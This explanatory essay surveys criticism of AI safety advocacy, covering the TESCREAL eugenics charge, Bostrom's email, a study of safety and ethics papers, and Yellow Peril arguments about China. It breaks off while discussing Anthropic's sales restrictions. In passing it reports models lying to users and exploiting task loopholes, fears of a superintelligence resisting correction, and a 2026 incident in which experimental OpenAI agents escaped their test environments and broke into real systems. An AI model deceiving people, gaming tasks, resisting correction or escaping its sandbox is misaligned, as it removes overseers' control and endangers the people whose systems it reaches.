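# Political criticism of AI safety advocacy and of how it treats China and other countries

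## Who are AI safety advocates, and what do their critics accuse them of?

AI safety advocates campaign or lobby for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some want governments to ban the most powerful systems, and some run companies that build them. Few people outside technology circles had heard of these advocates before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By the autumn of 2026 they had critics in both Washington and Beijing. On 13 September the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed a leading American proposal to slow AI down as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. The next day President Donald Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Scholars of AI ethics and writers on the left had already been attacking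 safety advocates for years on other grounds, including racism.

### Why advocates fear a catastrophe

The worry starts with how companies make these systems. A modern AI model's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than from engineers writing it line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs look right, but the engineers cannot tell from the weights what goals the model has or how it will act in a new situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) builds its case on this problem. If nobody can set a model's goals directly, then more capable and more independent models are agents whose goals nobody has really checked. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent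 it.

People can correct such faults while the models are less capable than humans. Advocates fear that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, could have the wrong goals and resist correction, leaving no second attempt. Scher and colleagues think such an AI could cause human extinction on purpose, to stop people from building rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Advocates call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They also worry about cyberattacks, engineered diseases and police-state surveillance, none of which requires an AI to escape human control.

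David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute and then quit, puts more weight on competition. In interviews with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger argued that a firm that lets AI make its decisions will beat one that waits for humans to approve them. He expects the people who hand over the most control to end up richest, but with their AI deciding how to spend the money. If this continues until machines run the mines, factories and security forces, human survival will depend on whether those machines serve human interests. Krueger thinks the end of humanity is "more likely than not" on the current course, but concedes that nobody knows how it would happen. Mattila doubts the doomsday scenarios and holds that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to give the state new powers.

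AI safety advocates and their critics can both cite expert opinion. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if someone builds AI better than humans at every task. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most experts reject claims of imminent danger to the species as scientifically unsupported. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can doubt that a danger is imminent and still take it seriously.

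In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into real systems on the internet. That figure comes from The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which otherwise attacks the advocates throughout. The two sides largely agree about the incident itself but disagree about what it implies about much stronger systems.

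### Three groups that critics often merge

AI safety advocates include at least three groups, though critics tend to lump them together as "doomers" or "the EAs." The groups disagree about China, and that disagreement matters for most of the critics' accusations.

The campaigners want governments to stop AI development beyond a certain point. PauseAI (2024) wants a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. GPT-4 is now so far behind that the demand covers all of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. ControlAI, a British non-profit that has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries, wants superintelligence prohibited. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Scher and colleagues work, wants a halt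 that might last decades. Krueger, who announced a new organisation, Evitable, in *AI is not inevitable*, would get rid of the giant AI data centres, the recent chips and the means of making more.

The public may agree more with the campaigners than with the industry. In a US poll that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, though the institute had an obvious interest in that result.

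Anthropic is a different kind of advocate because it builds the technology it warns about. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He also wants democracies to form a coalition that shares AI chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. In September 2026, he added a call for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. But he considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

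Eli Lifland (2026) quotes those words to disagree with them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal.

The third group is the researchers and funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its best-known offshoot is longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. One of the funders is Coefficient Giving, which gets much of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to AI safety at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, on current plans, more than $1 billion in 2026.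 The large grants it names go mainly to research, such as $160 million for a new organisation working on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

Critics have some reason to merge these groups. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who also funds safety work, both invested early in Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who works at the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), although her brother Dario now keeps his distance from the movement. Some insiders also dislike the closeness. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, safety researcher Daniel Filan compared it to finding that people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

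Advocates who share donors still disagree about strategy, however. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) divides their strategies into two. One is to work for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. The other assumes that no pause will come and aims to get safety-minded companies as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead to do alignment research just before superintelligence arrives. Supporters of the second plan want Anthropic to be winning, while many supporters of the first think it should stop. Alexander wants to keep both options open, and complains that newer advocates treat the second plan as a plot by people who want AI to go faster.

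### What the proposals would mean abroad

Most of what advocates want from their own governments is fairly routine domestic policy, such as testing and incident reports. Four proposals go further, and most of them involve compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI.

Export controls are government limits on selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to certain countries. The United States already applies them to China, and Amodei wants them to be broader and stricter. MIRI's researchers also want export controls, but as part of an agreement led jointly by the United States and China, so the controls would apply to countries that didn't join. The criticism that "AI safety people" want to starve China of chips therefore fits Amodei's position but not MIRI's plan. American policy is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December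 2026, describes the US government as choosing between making deals with China and robust enforcement, with something in between more likely.

Monitoring compute would let governments see who is training which models. PauseAI lists methods including chip tracking, data-centre inspections, energy monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues would also cap the size of new training runs at a level that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, would have exceeded.

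Limits on open-weight models are the least developed of the four. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot withdraw it after release. Krueger expects an open version of any dangerous system to appear within about a year unless governments prevent such systems from existing or spreading. The campaigners' main proposals would restrict these models indirectly, through caps on training or, in PauseAI's case, through an international agency that would have to approve each deployment. PauseAI would also consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods. Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, so these rules would affect Beijing early.

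The last proposal is a treaty, which PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks for a "trust but verify" regime. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### The critics and their charges

AI ethics scholars study the harm AI does now, through biased decisions, surveillance or badly paid data work. They charge that talk of future catastrophe serves rich countries and technology firms and draws attention away from people AI already hurts. Transformer quotes the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, making almost the same complaint. Two critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, go further and trace the advocates' ideas, which they label TESCREAL, to eugenics.

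Critics on the anti-racist and anti-war left say that warnings about Chinese AI revive the Yellow Peril, the old Western fear of East Asian people as a threatening mass, and help to justify an arms race. Not all critics of the China argument make this charge. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, but does not accuse him of prejudice.

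Open-source and free-market advocates say that safety rules would entrench the biggest firms and shut out everyone else. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which firms shape the regulations that govern them to their own advantage. The Newsmax column *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026), for example, warns that Anthropic's preferred rules would empower a "small, aligned elite".

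The populist right accuses AI safety advocates of being a globalist cult of self-appointed experts who want to restrict ordinary Americans and hold back the country's economy. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) describes a White House memo that makes a similar charge. It also describes a post by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, who likened AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because he sees both as an enlightened few restricting other people for those people's own good. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) reports that the administration is casting effective altruists as the enemy. But populists are split on this. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, neither of whom is a globalist, recently joined Bernie Sanders in endorsing a declaration on AI that calls for keeping humans in charge.

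Finally, the Chinese state says that American calls for a slowdown are a cover for holding China back and keeping an American monopoly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily as saying that the calls are also meant to win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

Amodei had asked for a slowdown and chip controls together, and Trump and the Global Times attacked different parts of that proposal. Trump objected to the slowdown, which would let China gain ground if American companies slowed down alone. The Global Times objected to the chip controls, which would make China lose some ground. Their criticisms are therefore compatible, although they seem to disagree about whom a slowdown would help.

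### Origins, effects and motives

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from switching between claims about origins (where an idea, or the money behind it, came from), effects (what a policy would do if a government adopted it), and motives (what the policy's supporters want).

Donors close to effective altruism invested early in Anthropic, which supports chip export controls, but that does not show whether the controls slow Chinese AI. The Newsmax column argues that the controls also leave more chips, perhaps at lower prices, for a few large American AI firms. If so, American chipmakers would have reason to resent the controls, but Amodei might still back them for the reason he gives, fear of AI-powered autocracy, and get the cheaper chips as a by-product. Even proof that he is sincere would not show that the controls are good policy.

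Origins and interests are still relevant. Shared funding is a decent reason to look for coordination, and a person who profits from a rule deserves closer questioning about it, but neither fact is enough on its own. The Stanford Review documents donations, past jobs and common funders among the people behind the summer's slowdown campaign, and infers a "premeditated effort" to exploit events. In a field this small, with so few funders, the same ties would probably exist if everyone had acted independently. Showing that there was a plan would require other evidence, such as messages or instructions.

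Motives are the hardest of the three to settle. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, has told fellow advocates that outsiders struggle to trust their stated motives because those motives often lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Critics can avoid this problem by making arguments that don't depend on motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting AI companies police themselves.

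## Does AI safety thinking have racist roots?

The most serious claim about the origins of AI safety is that it descends from eugenics, the project of breeding a "better" human population. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made this case in a 2024 article in the journal First Monday. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google over a paper on the dangers of language models, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They discussed the article before publication at a live Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, where Gebru said she had expected an indirect connection with eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

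Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the things a person can. Their criticism also covers safety advocates, because they place them in the same movement as the people building AGI.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres point out that companies are spending billions on AGI, but nobody agrees on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while the people who popularised the term had in mind a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Engineers normally test a machine against the job it is built for. AGI is meant to do everything, so it has no specific job to test against, and Gebru and Torres therefore think nobody can properly test it for safety.

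The article argues that the industry is trying to build AGI because the people who set its goals and fund it share seven overlapping ideologies, according to Globaia's summary, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. TESCREAL is an acronym of the seven names.

| Ideology | Main idea | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman", with far longer lives and better minds | Biologist Julian Huxley's 1957 essay; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
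| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespans should grow without limit, through technology and free markets | The Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake humans and transform history | A word coined in 1991; Ray Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and sentient AIs should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's 2010 manifesto |
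| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better, especially about AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should calculate how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, 2011 |
| Longtermism | The long-term future should be a priority | Oxford philosophers, late 2010s |

The historical link between eugenics and AI safety thinking is transhumanism. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people on this theory from 1909 until 1979. Huxley, who wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. From the 1970s, genetic engineering seemed to offer a quicker way to change people than selective breeding, which takes many generations. Torres calls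 the enthusiasm for such technologies a second wave of eugenics. Modern transhumanists combined Huxley's goal with the new methods, and the other ideologies developed around them.

The same people also appear across these movements. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to popularise the idea of existential risk, posted on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and helped found longtermism. Yudkowsky moved in Extropian circles before founding the institute that became MIRI, to which the investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million. Donors from the same circles helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

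Longtermism makes all this a reason to care about AI more than anything else. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future digital people. Suppose a project cut the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40, a change far too small for anyone to detect. Multiplying the two numbers gives 10^18 expected lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Torres compares the 10^58 with the 1.3 billion people in severe poverty today, a number that is negligible in such a calculation.

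Gebru and Torres conclude that the promise of paradise and the threat of doom both serve to justify building AGI. Paradise is the promised reward, while the threat of doom supports the claim that only the right people can be trusted to build it. The harms fall on people far from Silicon Valley, such as the Kenyan workers who were paid as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Gebru and Torres want developers to go back to systems that have a defined purpose and can be tested.

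The article attacks AI enthusiasts as much as people who fear AI. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces boosters and "doomers" to common origins, and told the Truthdig audience that they mainly disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Critics who use the eugenics charge to defend the AI industry therefore overlook that it is also aimed at AI boosters. Gebru and Torres don't want anyone to build AGI, which puts them fairly close to PauseAI and MIRI on policy. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared one of Gebru's talks in *Two important recent AI talks* expected forum readers to dislike most of it but to agree with her that AGI is inherently unsafe.

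### How well the history holds up

Huxley's link to eugenics is well supported. In *Julian Huxley and the Continuity of Eugenics in Twentieth-century Britain*, Weindling (2012) writes that Huxley contributed considerably to both eugenic thought and evolutionary theory, and traces eugenic thought past the Second World War.

Transhumanists usually reply that they would leave decisions about enhancement to individuals and families, whereas the old eugenicists relied on the state. *Creating a Higher Breed*, a scholarly chapter on transhumanism and Anglo-American eugenics, calls this denial untenable. The difference still seems important, because much of what people find monstrous about California's programme is that officials sterilised people against their will, which a couple choosing an embryo does not do. However, a community can give up coercion and still rank people by intelligence, and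 the ranking is what bears on racism.

The historical link is weaker for movements further removed from transhumanism. Effective altruism began with global poverty, and someone who donates money for malaria nets owes little to Huxley. Ozy Brennan notes in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that effective altruists often accept the argument about AI risk without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Ideas could have spread between the groups through shared members, but the overlap doesn't show which ideas did.

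Gebru and Torres also have evidence that doesn't depend on the movement's intellectual ancestry. Messages on the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 ranked races by intelligence, while some members worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis. Torres complains that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that suggested genes might partly explain racial gaps in IQ scores. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an average IQ of 100 and awarded points only for IQs above 120. If Cremer is right, the scoring system is more telling than anything about Huxley, because it concerns how the movement judged living people.

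### Bostrom's email

The best-known message on the Extropians' list came from Bostrom, then a student in London. In 1996 he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, according to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. He also wrote that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out that hatred.

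Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023 after hearing that somebody was digging through the archive. In his *Apology for an Old Email* he called it "disgusting" and said it didn't represent his views "then or now". He said it came from a discussion of offensive ways of communicating and that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to disparities in cognitive capacity, and left it to people with more knowledge to debate whether genes also play a role in differences between groups. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement.

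Many effective altruists were unimpressed by the apology. The forum user "pseudonym" wrote in *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that it read like damage control from someone who might still hold the views to some degree, and called the passage about genes a dog-whistle. Habiba Banu wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that debating race and IQ was exceptionally hard emotionally, and declined to argue at length in the comments. The forum's *Bostrom apology* page also lists a statement from the Centre for Effective Altruism, an anonymous call for Bostrom to step down as director of his institute, and a post complaining that the criticism stifled honest discussion.

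According to EdCentral, an education news digest, Oxford condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation. In August 2023, the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and that it found his apology sincere. Bostrom has posted this part of the university's message below the apology, with some text omitted.

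Bostrom was the subject of the investigation and chose this extract himself, so it is weaker evidence than the full report would be. Still, its wording is clear, and it is decent evidence against calling him a racist today. The phrase "then or now" is harder to accept, because he wrote in the email that he thought the sentence was true. None of this affects whether a superintelligent AI would be dangerous.

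### Whether origins matter to the argument

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin rather than by the reasons for it. Galton, a eugenicist, also worked out the statistical idea of correlation. Researchers now use his methods to audit algorithms for racial bias, and his support for eugenics doesn't lead people to dismiss those audits.

The argument for AI risk has to be judged in the same way. Its main premise, that engineers cannot set or check a model's goals, is a claim about machine learning, and its truth doesn't depend on what Huxley believed. Nor does the argument need the 10^58 future people. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify a lot of worry on ordinary moral views. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and think the danger is substantial. They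 mostly treat arguments from one-in-a-billion chances as an embarrassing paradox. If Brennan is right, the real disagreement with Torres is over how likely the disaster is.

Gebru could reply that the idea of "general intelligence" is itself suspect. Contributors to the first book on AGI, in 2007, noted that the subject was nearly taboo because of the controversies around *The Bell Curve*. If intelligence is not one thing that people and machines can have more or less of, it may be confused to talk of an AI as far above humans as humans are above cockroaches. But the danger doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. The escaped OpenAI agents were a problem whatever one thinks of IQ, and more capable agents of the same kind would be a bigger problem.

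Another objection is that the bundle groups together people who strongly reject each other's conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom Gebru and Torres also put in the bundle, thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths of sick children. Brennan concedes that the two share assumptions most people would find odd, such as that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, and a visitor from the Middle Ages might find "liberal democracy" a useful name for them, but the name would be much less useful for predicting what either party wanted to do. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all.

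Some left-wing futurists have gone further and called the whole TESCREAL acronym conspiracy thinking. That seems unfair, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom would fit most of its seven labels. But the acronym is a poor description of many other people who fear AI. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, for example, also want humans kept in charge of AI, and neither is known as a transhumanist. Gebru herself says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists to have warned about extinction, came from outside the bundle. She is puzzled by Bengio's change of mind, which she says followed a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and she compares the movement to a secular religion. That comparison may be fair, but Bengio may simply have heard a good argument.

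*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an effective altruist reply to Gebru and Torres, uses their method against them by tracing their talk of secular religion to arguments among twentieth-century theologians. This history may be right, but the origins of their criticism are as beside the point as the origins of AI safety thinking.

### Whose harms count as a catastrophe

Critics make a stronger argument when they say that safety researchers leave certain people out than when they say that the field's ideas descend from racist ones. Mírian Silva, of the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro, of the Data & Society Research Institute, try to measure the omission in *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026.

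They take their theory from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican philosopher who argued that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he were humanity in general. If AI safety has inherited this habit, then "a risk to humanity" means a risk to white, middle-class men, and harm to Black people is classed as something less important.

To test this, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort the papers by topic and code the relevant ones for methods, harms and race. The final set had 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Silva and Oduro also stated which results would count against them.

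Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only about 1% used evidence from human participants, the kind of evidence that studies of harm to Black communities often use. Silva and Oduro infer that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

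Some of this follows from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. Their rules put research on social bias in language models under ethics, unless the researchers treat it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. They admit this and rely on measures that they consider independent of the sorting. One is how often safety papers mention race, but that depends on the sorting too, because moving the papers on bias out of the safety category also removes most of the mentions of race. Their measure of vocabulary is better. Of the 254 papers in either category that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Even so, a researcher who finds that a model treats Black users worse will naturally, and correctly, call it bias.

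A bigger difficulty is that the safety papers hardly mention anybody. Nearly three-quarters of them are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. A paper on how a model stores facts has no reason to name any community. Wynter's theory would explain the pattern only if safety researchers were worrying about harms to some more favoured group, and the findings don't include that comparison. Few of the papers are about catastrophes either. Only 28, or 1.3%, dealt with AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro found this surprising, but the study left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of that work appears.

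The same data also seem to count against the complaint that talk of catastrophe crowds out work on present harms, at least in published research. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 and overtook ethics papers, but ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, slightly faster than the conferences themselves grew. Ethics papers that focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Silva and Oduro didn't count money or political attention, and safety could have crowded out ethics there.

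Their argument is much stronger when it turns to the harm that safety measures themselves cause. Several of the papers they collected found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers framed and published these results as ethics work. In medicine, judging whether a drug is safe includes looking at its side effects. AI safety researchers who leave the side effects of their own measures to another field are likely to miss some, and the people harmed as a result are disproportionately Black.

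### What the critics can still say about origins

When an interviewer asked Tegmark about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that "once we're all extinct", the other issues will "cease to even matter". Hinton has likewise called machines replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In one sense this concern covers everyone, since human extinction would kill Black people too. But the greater severity of extinction settles which problem to work on only if extinction is likely enough and work on one problem reduces work on the other. Someone the police have wrongly arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match has already been harmed, and might reasonably want someone to fix the problem.

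Critics respond to the charge of genetic fallacy by arguing that an idea's origins can still shape how its terms are defined. Existential risk is defined as the risk of extinction or of a loss of humanity's prospects. Anyone can see why extinction is bad, but deciding which futures count as a loss of prospects requires a view about what humanity is supposed to become. Torres says Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined it in terms of transhumanism. Bostrom also described the worst disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which Torres applies to the Second World War and the 1918 flu. Slavery would also be a ripple by this measure, so using it involves a choice about which harms to count.

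This criticism applies much more strongly to longtermists than to most campaigners. Someone who wants to stop AI from killing eight billion people can drop the argument about humanity's potential without weakening their case, but it is essential to a case that rests on 10^58 digital people. Brennan says that in practice big effective altruist funders split their money between causes that help people now and causes that mainly help people later, so even those who accept longtermism rarely follow it fully.

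Definitions also matter in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out what a model would have to do before the company must act. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, hiring or the courts. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and NVIDIA's requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

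## Do warnings about Chinese AI draw on anti-Asian prejudice?

Some critics also see racism in how Americans talk about China. Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher who studies race and technology, argues that talk of an AI arms race revives the old Western fear of the Yellow Peril. She made this argument in a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and again in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), an article in the journal Big Data & Society. In *China in Global Tech Discourse*, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak of AI Now similarly call the usual stories about Chinese technology "often Sinophobic" and complain that they treat the country as a monolith.

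In her essay, McInerney condemns the Chinese government's violent persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and says concern about Chinese surveillance is urgent and necessary. She asks when criticism of China's government becomes criticism of Chinese people.

### The clash of civilisations and the Yellow Peril

Much of McInerney's evidence comes from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the US government chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The commission wrote that the United States "must win" the AI competition with China, and called it "also a values competition". McInerney also cites a 2017 Pentagon report warning that the United States might lose its superiority if China got the same technologies at the same time. On this view, any gain for China is a loss for America, and the winner will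 dominate everyone else.

McInerney compares these texts with *The Clash of Civilizations?*, a 1993 essay by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Huntington thought conflicts between civilisations were harder to settle than political or economic ones, because people can't change what they are in the way governments can change a policy or compromise over a tariff. If the rivalry over AI is a conflict of this kind, nothing China did would end it. McInerney thinks the commission's report makes such a conflict look inevitable and just.

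The historian Michael Adas showed that Europeans in the nineteenth century ranked other peoples by their machines and used the ranking to justify colonial rule. McInerney infers that the AI race is partly a contest over racial superiority, and that the fear in it comes from the idea of the Yellow Peril. A 1971 Webster's dictionary partly defined the term as a danger to Western civilisation from the growing power of "Oriental people". The same fear helped to produce laws against Asian immigration in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

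Techno-Orientalism, a newer version of the stereotype, portrays East Asia as technologically advanced but inhuman or menacing. In *Hot Take*, an episode of their podcast, Drage and McInerney trace it to Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), which argued that the West had depicted the East as backward in order to see itself as modern. By the 1980s this depiction no longer fit Japan, so Western writers began to portray the country as ahead in technology but morally deficient. Films such as *Blade Runner* used Asian-looking cities as the setting for futures in which nobody can tell people from machines. The link between Asians and machines is older. Colonial employers thought Chinese labourers were insensitive and suited to dull, repetitive work, and McInerney sees the same idea in descriptions of modern China as a "human factory".

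The Japanese example is some of McInerney's best evidence. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and an American ally, so the people who found its technology sinister can't have been reacting to a communist government. But the Soviet Union is a good counterexample, because Americans also talked about racing the Soviets into space and defending the American way of life, and the Soviet leaders were mostly white. Rivalry between great powers therefore seems to be enough to produce this kind of language. Prejudice could still make it more persuasive when the rival is China, which is roughly what McInerney claims, but quotations from official reports can't show how much more. An experiment comparing how people respond to identical warnings about China and Russia would be better evidence.

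### Who talks this way

Many people who use this language oppose AI safety rules. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, describes how Americans reacted when DeepSeek released R1 that January. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who later likened AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Povolny complains that people stopped discussing how to oversee AI and started using China as a reason to abandon safeguards. McInerney likewise accuses technology bosses, including Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg, of telling governments that regulation would make America fall behind.

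On his podcast in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk how likely it was that machines would take over the world, and Musk put the chance at 10% or 20% within ten years. Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese", according to GovTech's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. He had just said that America was in a race with China, according to the transcript in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*. Cruz chairs the Senate committee that oversees the industry, and has dismissed a bill to monitor dangerous AI as the product of far-fetched warnings. His joke makes little sense to someone who fears losing control of AI, because a robot that no longer takes orders is about as dangerous to Americans whichever country it comes from.

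The charge came up again in October 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington and left without any substantial agreement on AI. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* linked talk of the race to the Yellow Peril, lynchings of immigrants and the Red Scare. Its examples include Kevin O'Leary, a businessman who hopes to build a huge data centre in Utah and says that China would take over if such building stopped. They also include Peter Thiel, who called China's technology sector a "Borg-like thing" under the control of the Communist Party. The Borg are cyborgs in *Star Trek* who share a single mind, which makes the comparison a clear case of techno-Orientalism. Thiel once gave money to the institute that became MIRI, but he now argues that regulating AI could give governments totalitarian power.

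Common Dreams concludes that the China threat is "nothing more than a performative manipulation" to justify an unpopular industry. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them. This opposition is a decent reason to suspect the industry of exaggerating the threat. However, people also exaggerate real dangers, and O'Leary's interest in a data centre is not evidence of what the Chinese government would do with better AI.

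It isn't fair to hold the joke or the Borg against campaigners who want a halt that includes both countries. McInerney relies on work from their side of the argument. Her essay cites a 2018 paper in which Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could lead to careless development and deepen mutual suspicion. ÓhÉigeartaigh helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Anthropic is a harder case, because it campaigns for AI safety and has also called China an adversary.

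### Anthropic's sales ban and Yao Shunyu's resignation

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But Chinese companies could get around this by setting up subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled by owners in a barred region, wherever it operates. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in one.

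Anthropic restricts access to its AI model, Claude, based on who owns a company, not on ethnicity. A Singapore software firm that was 60% owned by a Beijing company would lose access even if everyone who worked there was Singaporean, while a California start-up with Chinese founders and American owners would keep it.

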